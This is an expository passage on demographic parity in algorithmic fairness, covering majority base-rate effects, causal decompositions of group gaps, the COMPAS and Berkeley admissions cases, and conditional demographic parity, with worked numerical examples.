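When the groups were the same size, any common selection rate between their base rates gave the same number of mistakes. When the sizes differ, a model that minimises total mistakes will tend to select from both groups at the majority's base rate. Suppose 1,600 applicants come from group 1 and 400 from group 0, with the same base rates of 60% and 40%. Starting from perfect predictions, a common rate of 60% produces 80 mistakes, all of them bad loans to group 0. A common rate of 40% produces 320, because the lender turns away 320 people from group 1 who would repay. Rates in between produce between 80 and 320 mistakes, so 60% is best.

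Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) prove a general version of this in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. If one group makes up more than half of the data, and the features and group together determine the outcome, the most accurate model that satisfies exact parity gives every group the majority's base rate. They also prove weaker results for approximate parity and for less predictable outcomes.

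Their experiments used training data in which one group made up 80%. These are the shares of each group that received a negative prediction, before and after training for parity:

| Data and prediction | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: will reoffend | 74.7% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| Adult: high income | 92.3% | 77.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |

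In both cases the majority's predictions hardly changed. Whether this hurts the minority depends on what is being predicted. In the Adult data, women were the minority, and many more of them were predicted to have a high income. In the COMPAS data, which cover American criminal defendants, the favourable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend. White defendants were the minority because of how Lei and colleagues drew the sample, and far fewer of them received that prediction.

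This effect can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Lei and colleagues also trained a model to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the protected attribute and blond people as the majority. After training for parity, the model classified 98.8% of the non-blond minority as women, up from 57.3%, but its overall accuracy barely changed.

The experiments used penalties during training, but the lender's arithmetic doesn't depend on the method. Quantile matching gives the same result if the aim is to change as few decisions as possible rather than to minimise squared changes. If the 80% majority scores 700 and the minority scores 640, moving everyone to 700 changes scores by an average of 12 points, whereas moving everyone to 688 changes them by an average of 19.2.

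Lei and colleagues remedy this by training the model for the worst case over a range of group proportions near the real ones, so that no group is the majority across the whole range. On the COMPAS data, this brought both rates to about 62%, close to the midpoint of the original rates, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The midpoint is not obviously fairer than the majority's rate, but developers can now see that they are choosing between the two, which they would not have noticed by looking only at accuracy and the parity gap.

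### Whether parity lasts on new data

A model can satisfy demographic parity on its training data and fail to satisfy it on new applicants. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the parity gap on training data with the gap on unseen data for ordinary training and three fairness penalties. All four methods had a larger gap on unseen data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the two gaps, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

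Laakom and colleagues also derive a limit on the expected discrepancy, and this limit is tighter when the groups are similar in size. For 2,000 people, the part of the limit that depends on group sizes is about five times as large when they are split 1,900 to 100 as when they are split equally. This makes sense because 100 people give a poor estimate of a group's selection rate.

Methods that adjust a model's outputs can offer firmer guarantees. For quantile matching, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest gap at any threshold is on average at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of people in the smaller group's sample. This holds for any original model and any population. The limit is 19 percentage points for n = 1,000, which is not very reassuring for a small lender, but it falls to 6 points for n = 10,000. The sample doesn't need recorded outcomes, so a lender can use recent applicants.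 *Set to Be Fair* (2025) extends such guarantees to models that give a set of possible answers instead of one.

The guarantee for quantile matching assumes that new applicants come from the same population as the sample. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change but people who would repay, and people who would not, look the same as before. A group's selection rate is

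base rate × approval rate among those who would repay + (1 − base rate) × approval rate among those who would not

Suppose the lender approves 80% of the applicants in group 0 who would repay and 30% of those who would not. With a base rate of 40%, the group's selection rate is 50%, and suppose group 1's is also 50%. If a recession lowers group 0's base rate to 30%, its selection rate falls to 45%, which opens a gap of 5 points even though the model has not changed. The gap is larger when the model better distinguishes applicants who would repay from those who would not. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can satisfy parity both before and after such a change only if the groups' base rates move in one particular proportion. A model that satisfied equalized odds before the recession would still satisfy it afterward.

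To fix this, they estimate the new base rates from applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, correct the scores, and reset each group's threshold. A lender that cared only about demographic parity could skip the estimates and adjust the thresholds until the groups' selection rates matched, since it can count its own approvals.

Moving a model to a new place causes similar problems. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) describes income models trained on data from 80,000 Californians and tested on data from other US states. Of the methods compared, Shifty had the least unfairness, but it lost a lot of accuracy and missed its target level of unfairness by the most. The paper's own method, STABLE, came closest to the target in the worst state. Because the target is a chosen level of unfairness rather than a maximum, a model that is fairer than planned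 also counts as having missed it.

Some systems first predict an outcome for each person and then choose decisions so that the predicted outcomes satisfy parity. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) found that on real income data about a third of the original disparity remained in the true outcomes, even though the constraint appeared to have removed all of it. A lender can check the same day whether it has equalised approvals, but if it equalises predicted benefits, it has to wait for the actual outcomes to learn whether the predictions were right.

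## Why demographic parity counts every link to the attribute as unfair

Group thresholds, penalties and quantile matching all remove the association between the protected attribute and the model's output, and none of them requires any information about what produced it. If the reason for removing the association is that it is unfair, then its origin must make no difference. So anyone who adopts demographic parity as a definition of fairness has to accept this assumption:

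> Any association between the protected attribute and the output is unfair, whatever produced it.

The assumption applies to the model's output, so the features may still be linked to the attribute. A lender may use income even if group 1 has higher incomes than group 0, provided that the final scores have the same distribution in both groups. Under quantile matching, for example, a higher income still moves an applicant up the ranking within their own group.

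### Drawing the links

A causal diagram represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, draw one for a college where women apply more often than men to certain departments. Its variables are gender (A), qualifications (Q), choice of department (D) and admission (Y). A *causal path* is a chain of arrows leading from the protected attribute to the outcome, and there are two:

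- **A → Y:** the college treats two people with the same qualifications and the same choice of department differently because of their gender.
- **A → D → Y:** gender affects which department people apply to, and the department affects their chance of admission.

Chiappa and Isaac consider the direct path certainly unfair, but they think the path through the department could be either fair or unfair. Rejecting more women because of the departments they chose might be fair on the college's part but unfair on society's part if somebody had discouraged women from applying to other departments. If the college lowered the admission rates of the departments that women prefer, it would be acting unfairly. The arrows are the same in all these cases, so the diagram shows which paths people have to judge but doesn't determine whether they are fair.

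The right criterion depends on which paths are judged unfair. If both the direct path from gender and the path through the department are unfair, Chiappa and Isaac recommend demographic parity, because a prediction that is independent of gender contains none of the unfair influence. If there is no direct path and the path through the department is fair, they recommend equalized odds or predictive parity, which allow predictions to differ by gender when outcomes do.

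None of the three criteria fits when one path from the protected attribute to the decision is fair and the other is unfair. A perfect predictor of a biased college's decisions would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity while reproducing all the bias. Demographic parity would remove the bias, but it would also remove the acceptable influence of department choice.

The size of a gap does not show which path produced it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) compares two accounts of an invented college where 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments and everyone else applies to arts and humanities. In the first, the college admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of the others regardless of gender, which comes to 59% of men and 45% of women. In the second, it admits 24% of men and 10% of women regardless of department. Both accounts produce a 14-point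 gap, due entirely to department choice in the first and to discrimination in the second. Demographic parity counts the two gaps as equally unfair.

### Who has to justify a path

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two starting points for judging causal paths from a protected attribute to a prediction. On the sceptical view, every path is discriminatory unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the attribute influences in a way people accept. Department choice might be one. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that people have specifically ruled out, such as a person's name.

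If there are no resolving variables, the sceptical view forbids every causal path from the attribute to the prediction, which Kilbertus and colleagues call a causal analogue of demographic parity. Much of the disagreement over parity may therefore be about the burden of proof. If nobody knows why women choose certain departments, a sceptic will treat the path from gender through department choice as unfair, while a benevolent observer will accept it. Demographic parity goes further than ordinary scepticism because it exempts no path, whatever the evidence.

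The meaning of an arrow from race or gender in a causal diagram isn't obvious, since nobody can randomly assign people a different race. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest studying stand-ins for these attributes that people can change, such as the name on an application. Demographic parity avoids the difficulty because checking it requires no causal claims.

### Links that are not causal

Two variables can be associated even if neither affects the other. Chiappa and Isaac give the example of exercise and heart health, which may be associated partly because age influences both. The same can happen with a protected attribute. Suppose that the lender's applicants from group 1 are older on average, and that older people are more likely to repay. Belonging to group 1 doesn't make anyone older, but age still contributes to the difference in repayment. Researchers call this association *spurious*.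 The word can mislead, because the difference in repayment is real, and the only mistake would be to interpret it as causal.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that causal definitions of fairness permit associations with the protected attribute that aren't effects of it. Definitions of health disparities count these associations, and so does demographic parity. A lender that based its decisions on age alone would fail demographic parity if the groups differed in age, even though group membership had no causal effect on the decisions.

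### Splitting the gap into three parts

With a causal diagram, researchers can divide a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Take the lender's base rates of 60% and 40%, and suppose that group membership influences income, that age differs between the groups, and that both influence repayment. One can go from group 0's rate to group 1's in steps:

| Applicants | Share who repay |
|---|---|
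| Group 0 as it is | 40% |
| The same people if they belonged to group 1 but kept their present incomes | 45% |
| The same people if they belonged to group 1 and had the incomes that go with it | 54% |
| Group 1 as it is | 60% |

The direct part is 5 points, the indirect part through income is 9, and the remaining 6 points are spurious. This last part compares two sets of people who now all belong to group 1, so it reflects how they differed to begin with, for example in age. In symbols, the gap is the sum of

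- **direct:** P(Y₁,W₀ | A = 0) − P(Y₀ | A = 0)
- **indirect:** P(Y₁ | A = 0) − P(Y₁,W₀ | A = 0)
- **spurious:** P(Y₁ | A = 1) − P(Y₁ | A = 0)

where Y₁ means that a person would repay if they belonged to group 1, Y₀ means the same for group 0, and Y₁,W₀ means that they would repay in group 1 with the income (W) they would have had in group 0. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the gap. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* applies the same decomposition to language models, as do other recent papers in their own fields.

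That 2026 paper uses a standard diagram, which separates the variables that the attribute may influence, such as income, from those it does not, such as age. The two middle rows of the table describe situations that never occurred, so nobody can observe them. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) shows that one can still calculate all three parts from ordinary data, under the large assumption that the standard diagram is correct and has no hidden common causes.

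The label "direct" also depends on the diagram. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds that, in the Adult income data, women's probability of a low income is about 19 percentage points higher than men's, and that about 16 of those points are direct. "Direct" here means only that the 16 points did not pass through the variables in the diagram. If sex affects income through a variable that the diagram omits, that effect will count as direct.

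Definitions of the parts also vary. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) measures the indirect effect by changing the intermediate variables while holding the group's direct influence fixed. If higher incomes alone would raise group 0's repayment rate from 40% to 46%, the indirect effect under this definition is 6 points instead of 9. The two values differ because income and group membership reinforce each other's effects on repayment in this example.

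### Choosing which parts may remain

Plečko and Bareinboim use the legal term *business necessity* for the set of paths that may influence a decision. Their rule for a path outside the set is that its effect on the prediction must be zero. For a path inside the set, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome. A lender that may take income into account therefore may not exaggerate its importance. For the lender's 20-point difference in repayment, the rule gives these results:

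| Accepted parts | Gap in average predicted repayment |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Spurious (age) | 6 points |
| Indirect (income) | 9 points |
| Indirect and spurious | 15 points |
| All three | 20 points |

If no paths are accepted, the three parts of the disparity must all be zero, so their sum is zero and demographic parity holds. Accepting every path leads to predictive parity, according to Plečko and Bareinboim. They conclude that the two criteria are ends of a spectrum, and that choosing between them means choosing which paths to accept. This identifies what the criteria's supporters disagree about, though it doesn't make the criteria compatible.

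The correspondence is less exact at the full end. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a score satisfies predictive parity if it equals the true chance of a positive outcome given all the features, and such a score also reproduces every effect at its actual size. But matching the sizes of the effects isn't enough to guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approved each applicant by lottery, with a probability equal to that applicant's true chance of repaying. All three effects on approval would match those on repayment, yet approved applicants from the group with the higher base rate would usually be more likely to repay.

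### The COMPAS dispute

The risk scores that ProPublica investigated in 2016 came from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10, which officials see as low, medium or high risk. The findings, from Broward County, Florida, began a long dispute about which criterion the tool should satisfy. Chiappa and Isaac report these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 52% | 39% |
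| Rated medium or high risk | 58% | 33% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates in the last two rows, which violate equalized odds. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity at the important thresholds. Later analyses confirmed this, but the scores could not satisfy both criteria because the base rates differed.

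Chiappa and Isaac argue that neither criterion is appropriate here. Police concentrate on a small number of neighbourhoods, often with many poor and non-white residents, so race influences who gets arrested and hence who appears to have reoffended. Race also influences the number of earlier arrests, which the tool uses as a predictor. Both criteria take the recorded outcome as given, so they would allow this influence. This is a good reason to reject them, but it doesn't justify demographic parity. That would require every path from race to recorded reoffending to be unfair, and Chiappa and Isaac show only that some are.

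Plečko and Bareinboim measured the parts separately, comparing white defendants with all others. They treated age and sex as associated with race but not caused by it. Race could influence juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the charge. They then imagined a court that accepted differences due to age and sex but no others, and built a new predictor to meet that standard. The table gives the effects in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means a higher rate or predicted risk for non-white defendants. (The paper measures the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, so their signs are negative there.)

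| Part | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions | New predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

The new predictor removes the direct and indirect parts, as far as the data can show, and keeps most of the difference due to age and sex. (One sentence in the paper lists the offence and charge variables as the accepted ones instead of age and sex, but this is a misprint.) The predictor still has a gap of about 2 points, which violates demographic parity.

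The direct effect in the COMPAS predictions is a problem even for someone who accepts every path. Accepted effects on the predictions have to match the effects on the outcome, but race had a direct effect of 6 points on the predictions and no detectable direct effect on recorded reoffending. That doesn't prove that the tool used race itself, because the 6 points may come from factors missing from the diagram. Chiappa and Isaac describe a 137-point assessment behind the scores, and the diagram includes only a few of the things it could cover.

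Plečko and Bareinboim also trained predictors for different sets of accepted variables. The predictor with no accepted variables had the smallest parity gap and departed most from predictive parity. The one that accepted the offence variables, age and sex had the largest parity gap, departed least from predictive parity, and predicted recorded reoffending more accurately. Accepting age and sex made little difference, so the choice here depends mostly on whether one thinks a defendant's record is a fair basis for prediction.

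### Parity constrains only the sum

Demographic parity requires only that the three parts of a gap add up to zero, so large effects can remain if they cancel each other out.

Suppose that W is a test score and that

W = 2A + U

where A is 1 or 0 and U varies between people in the same way in both groups. Members of group 1 score 2 points higher on average. If the model's output is W − 2A, it equals U, which is independent of A. Demographic parity holds exactly. But the model subtracts 2 points from everyone in group 1 because of their group, so two people with the same test score get different outputs. The direct effect is −2, the indirect effect through the test is +2, and the total is zero.

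Whether the subtraction is objectionable depends on where the extra 2 points came from. The subtraction corrects an error if the test overstates the ability of group 1, but it penalises members of group 1 for their group if they are better prepared. Demographic parity doesn't distinguish these cases. Chiappa and Isaac's claim that an independent prediction contains none of the unfair influence is therefore true only of the net influence.

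Group thresholds and quantile matching both rely on this kind of cancellation. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no parity gap is almost never enough to remove the separate causal effects.

So parity and its causal analogue can each hold without the other. The output W − 2A satisfies parity although two causal paths connect it to the group. A decision based only on age has no causal path from the group but fails parity if the groups differ in age. Parity is based on the assumption that every link contributes to unfairness, but a decision can satisfy it by offsetting a link as well as by removing it.

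### Equal outcomes and equal treatment

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) also base an objection on cancellation. They argue that researchers have wrongly used demographic parity, which concerns equal outcomes, to represent the ideal of equal treatment. Their alternative uses *Shapley values*, which assign each feature a contribution to a prediction. The contributions add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. A model satisfies their version of equal treatment if the contributions have the same joint distribution in every group.

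This condition implies demographic parity, because if the contributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, so does their total. The reverse doesn't hold. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features. In one group the first feature is usually high and the second is always negative, while in the other group the two are swapped. The totals therefore have the same distribution in both groups even though the contributions are distributed differently. To detect such cases, they train a second model to guess people's group from the contributions. If it does better than chance, they take that as evidence of unequal treatment.

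Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the problem as a model discriminating in favour of a group on one feature and against it on another. That describes some models well, but it is an odd way to describe the example, where the model applies one formula to everybody and never uses group membership. It treats everyone equally in the ordinary sense, and the groups reach similar totals in different ways.

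Mougan and colleagues' version of equal treatment also assumes that every link to the protected attribute is unfair. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for several features, including income, and incomes differ between groups. The contribution of income will then differ too, and the model will fail their test even if other features cancel the difference. Their criterion is stricter than demographic parity, so anyone who thinks some differences between groups are legitimate has even more reason to object to it.

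### Why counterfactual fairness is a different criterion

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is about individuals. It requires that a person's prediction be the same as if they had belonged to another group, with everything that depends on the group changed accordingly. Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that this criterion is essentially equivalent to demographic parity. Silva replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the two coincide only under strong causal assumptions.

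In Silva's counterexample, a score X has a bell-shaped distribution in each group. The model subtracts the group's average from X and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the output is how many standard deviations a person is above or below their own group's average. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

Judging counterfactual fairness also requires knowing how each person would have scored in the other group. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores a person would have in group 0 and in group 1. If ρ is 1, someone who is one standard deviation above the average in group 0 would also be one standard deviation above the average in group 1, and the model is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the same person would on average be only half a standard deviation above the average in group 1, and might be well above or below that. The model's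 output for this person would usually change, so the model isn't counterfactually fair.

Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody sees the same person in both groups. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would reveal only one of each person's two scores. Data can therefore show that the model satisfies demographic parity, but not that it is counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee parity either. If changing someone's group would leave their age as it is, a decision based on age alone is counterfactually fair, whether or not the groups differ in age. The examples compare as follows:

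| Output | Demographic parity | No causal path from the group | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| W − 2A, where W = 2A + U | Yes | No | Yes, if U would be the same in either group |
| Age alone, when the groups differ in age | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from own group's average, with ρ = 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity sometimes agree. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) considers measurement bias in which race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. In that setting, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. The paper also proves that in certain settings the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for a population without the bias. This is about the best case for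 the assumption behind parity, because the association between race and the record comes entirely from errors in the record, so there is no legitimate difference for parity to remove.

### Two causal stories with the same statistics

If people could tell from data whether an association was legitimate, there would be less reason to treat every association alike. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, prove that the statistics of the group, the outcome and the score are not always enough. They construct two situations in which these statistics are identical but the most accurate score seems unfair in one and reasonable in the other. Applied to a lender, with the groups coded as 1 and −1, the situations are these:

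- **Profiling:** Group membership is associated with repayment, and a person's financial activity is a noisy sign of whether they will repay. The most accurate score is financial activity plus A, so it rewards people for belonging to group 1. The lender could do the same thing less openly by using a stand-in for the group, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home.
- **Wealth:** Group membership is associated with wealth, and wealth alone determines a person's chance of repaying. The most accurate score is simply wealth.

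Hardt and colleagues choose the distributions so that each group's scores are distributed the same way in both situations, and anyone with score r repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), regardless of group or situation. Together with the groups' sizes, these two facts determine the joint distribution of group, outcome and score. In both situations, about 88% of group 1 and 12% of the other group repay.

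This result is stronger than the college example with the 14-point gap. In that example, the overall admission rates differed between the two accounts, so someone who knew those rates could tell the accounts apart. Here, the rates, the error rates and everything else one can calculate from group, outcome and score are the same.

The score fails demographic parity and equalized odds in both situations, and satisfies predictive parity in both. No test that uses only these statistics can pass the wealth score and fail the profiling score. According to Hardt and colleagues, adding the features to the data does not help much unless one knows what the features mean or makes assumptions about their causes. An auditor who has only the statistics must therefore treat both lenders alike, and applying demographic parity is one way to do so. It flags the profiling as unfair, but also flags the lender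 that looks only at wealth.

Kilbertus and colleagues restate the result in terms of resolving variables. Even if everyone agrees on which variables are acceptable, no criterion based on the statistics alone can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor discriminates along some other path. The proof requires probabilities that match exactly, and researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such coincidences don't occur. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that these coincidences arise naturally when somebody designs a predictor.

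## Demographic parity within groups of comparable people

An auditor who sees only group, outcome and score cannot distinguish the lender that profiles its applicants from the lender that looks only at wealth. To tell them apart, the auditor must know more about the applicants and be willing to judge what counts as a good reason for a difference in scores. The wealth lender gives the same scores to people with the same wealth, whichever group they belong to. The profiling lender gives members of group 1 two points more than members of the other group with the same financial activity.

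*Conditional demographic parity* makes this comparison into a criterion. It requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some accepted respect, E:

P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = 0), for every value e

Makhlouf and colleagues call this conditional statistical parity, and Wei and Niethammer trace the shorter name "conditional parity" to a 2017 paper by Ritov and others.

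What the formula requires depends on E. If E is the same for everybody, the formula is ordinary demographic parity. If E is the outcome Y, it is equalized odds. If E is all the features a model uses, any model that does not use the protected attribute satisfies the formula.

### A college with two departments

Suppose a college has two departments. The first admits 60% of its applicants and the second admits 20%, regardless of sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the first department, and of 100 women, 20 do.

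| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| First department | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Second department | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Whole college | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The college has a parity gap of 24 percentage points, but the gap within each department is zero. Women are admitted at a lower rate overall because most of them apply to the department that rejects most applicants. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts.

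Suppose the college wanted demographic parity but kept 60 places in the first department and 20 in the second. It would have to admit 40 men and 40 women, which it could do only by admitting all 20 women who applied to the first department, giving all 20 places in the second to women, and rejecting every man who applied there. Anyone who thinks department choice is a fair reason for the gap will find this absurd.

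A gentler solution would be for the college to move 20 places from the first department to the second. Each could then admit 40% of its applicants, and both demographic parity and conditional demographic parity would hold. The gap comes both from where people apply and from how the college distributes its places, and conditional demographic parity does not require anyone to justify that distribution.

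### Admissions at Berkeley

The standard real example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the 8,442 male applicants and 35% of the 4,321 female applicants. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, report that an associate dean feared a lawsuit. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible and published their results in 1975. Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. After allowing for which departments people had applied to, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

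Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |

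In total, these departments admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men and 557 of 1,835 women, according to *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*, so the parity gap was about 14 percentage points. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues average the six departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its share of all applicants, male and female. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women.

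Nearly all of this 4-point difference comes from department A. In the other five departments, small advantages to men in some and to women in others almost cancel. Wachter and colleagues attribute the result in department A to chance, because few women applied there. But if sex made no difference to admission in that department, a gap of 20 points would arise less than once in 10,000 times. Either the department favoured women, or the 108 women who applied were stronger on average than the men. The women could have been stronger if all but exceptional women had been put off applying. Equal admission rates would then have been unfair to those who applied, even though they were compared only with men applying to the same department.

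### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Kamiran and Calders, who had helped to introduce demographic parity as a constraint on classifiers in 2009, soon came to think that such constraints went too far. In 2011, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, illustrated the problem with the Adult data. Women in those data work 36.4 hours a week on average and men work 42.4. If an employer paid both sexes the same on average, men would earn less than women for the same hours. (Hours cannot explain most of the difference in the data, though, since women's average income is only about 36% of men's.)

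Their solution is to split the gap:

total gap = explained gap + unexplained gap

explained gap = Σ (share of men with E = e − share of women with E = e) × r(e)

Here r(e) is the average of the men's and women's selection rates among people with E = e, an estimate of the rate everyone would have faced without discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the unexplained part "bad discrimination" and want developers to remove only that part.

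In the college above, the explained gap is 0.6 × 60% − 0.6 × 20%, or 24 points, which is the whole gap. Now suppose both departments favour men. The first admits 65% of men and 55% of women, and the second admits 25% of men and 15% of women. The college then admits 57 men and 23 women, a gap of 34 points. The departments' average rates are still 60% and 20%, so the explained gap is still 24 points and the unexplained gap is 10.

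Using each department's actual admission rate, instead of the average of the two sexes' rates, would understate the discrimination against women. In this example, the actual rates are 63% and 17%, because the first department's applicants are mostly men, whom it favours, and the second department's are mostly women. The explained gap would rise to 27.6 points and the unexplained gap would fall to 6.4, because part of the discrimination would be counted as a difference between departments. A model trained on those rates could treat men and women in each department equally and still penalise women through their choice of department.

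However, using the average is also an assumption. It is reasonable if the bias helps about as many men as it harms women, and if everyone who reaches a fixed standard succeeds, as with many loans. Žliobaitė and colleagues acknowledge that universities may have a fixed number of places. The average rates would change how many people each department admits, from 63 to 60 in the first and from 17 to 20 in the second.

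For Berkeley's six largest departments, the formula gives an explained gap of about 18 percentage points in favour of men and an unexplained gap of about 4 points in favour of women. The explained gap can therefore be larger than the total gap, which here is about 14 points in favour of men.

The unexplained part can also be misleading because it is a sum across departments. If the first department favoured men by 10 points and the second favoured women by 10, the unexplained gap would be zero, even though both departments discriminated. Conditional demographic parity is stricter, since it requires a zero gap in every department.

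To train a model without the unexplained part, Žliobaitė and colleagues change the historical records. Their method, *local massaging*, ranks the applicants within each department by how likely they were to be admitted. It then changes the lowest-ranked admitted men to rejections and the highest-ranked rejected women to admissions, until both sexes have the average admission rate. The developer trains the model on the changed records.

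They also tested methods that remove the whole gap. Whether these methods overcorrected depends on which reasons for the gap one accepts. On the Adult data, the methods created an unexplained gap in favour of women if one accepts marital status as a reason for differences in income. The same happened in Dutch census data if one accepts education as a reason.

### Conditional demographic disparity

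Wachter and colleagues start from the same idea but want evidence that a European court could use. They compare women's share of the people admitted with women's share of the people rejected, rather than comparing selection rates. *Conditional demographic disparity* exists when, among people with the same accepted attributes, a protected group makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those admitted.

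At the college where neither department discriminates, women make up 35% of those admitted and 60% of those rejected. In the first department they make up 20% of both groups, and in the second 80% of both, so the conditional disparity is zero. Zero conditional disparity is equivalent to conditional demographic parity. If women are 20% of those admitted and 20% of those rejected in a department, they are also 20% of its applicants, so they have the same chance of admission there as men.

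In Berkeley's six largest departments, women were 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. Wachter and colleagues then average the departments' figures, weighted by number of applicants, and get 42% and 40%. (Their table omits 40 of the men admitted to department B. Including them gives 41% and 39%, which leaves the difference unchanged.)

Wachter and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the disparity rather than a pass or fail. In a system that affects millions of people, even a trivial disparity will be statistically significant, so a significance test is little help in judging whether the disparity matters. They also warn against searching every combination of attributes for a violation. If an auditor tests 100 combinations at the usual 5% level, about five will appear biased by chance even if the system is perfectly fair. They therefore prefer an average over all the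 combinations, unless there was already good reason to suspect bias against a particular group.

The size of the disparity depends on the size of the group. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the majority but only 25% of a minority that makes up 1% of applicants. The minority will be about 0.5% of the people approved and 1.5% of those rejected, a difference of only one point. If the two groups were equally large, the same selection rates would give a difference of about 27 points. A judge who saw only the shares might dismiss the minority's case, so the evidence should include the selection rates too.

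### Resolving variables and proxies

The formula for conditional demographic parity works with any E, including ones that nobody should accept. For example, if a lender compared only applicants who speak the same language at home, a gap between ethnic groups might disappear, but this would do little to show that the lending was fair.

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if people accept its influence on the decision, such as department choice. They use *proxy* more narrowly than usual, for a variable such as language that people also think should not affect the decision. Both kinds of variable can lie on a causal path from the attribute to the decision and correlate strongly with the attribute, so classifying a variable as resolving or as a proxy requires a judgment about whether it should affect the decision.

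Kilbertus and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's discussion of Berkeley in treating the direct influence of gender on admission, apart from any influence through department choice, as what matters. They call any influence that bypasses the resolving variables *unresolved discrimination*.

Proxies need different treatment, and leaving them out of the model may not be enough. Suppose that a proxy P influences another feature X:

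X = αA + βP + noise

and that the lender's score is

R = λ₁P + λ₂X

If someone changed P by one unit and left the applicant's group unchanged, the score would change by λ₁ + λ₂β. Deleting P from the model sets λ₁ to zero, but the proxy still influences the score through X. To remove that influence, the lender has to keep P in the model and set λ₁ = −λ₂β. With β = 3 and λ₂ = 2, for example, the weight on P must be −6.

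The score can still depend on group membership afterwards, because A also influences X directly through α. Kilbertus and colleagues deliberately allowed this because they designed the method for their benevolent view, on which a remaining parity gap is acceptable. A supporter of conditional demographic parity would object to any part of the gap that the resolving variables did not account for.

### Who chooses the variable?

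Makhlouf and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can game the criterion through the choice of E, and recommend leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers. Žliobaitė and colleagues also want the law or experts to decide. In their experiments on the Adult data, race explains none of the income gap between men and women, but "relationship", whose values include husband and wife, explains a large part of it. They think this variable clearly captures gender, but leave lawyers to decide whether it is an acceptable explanation.

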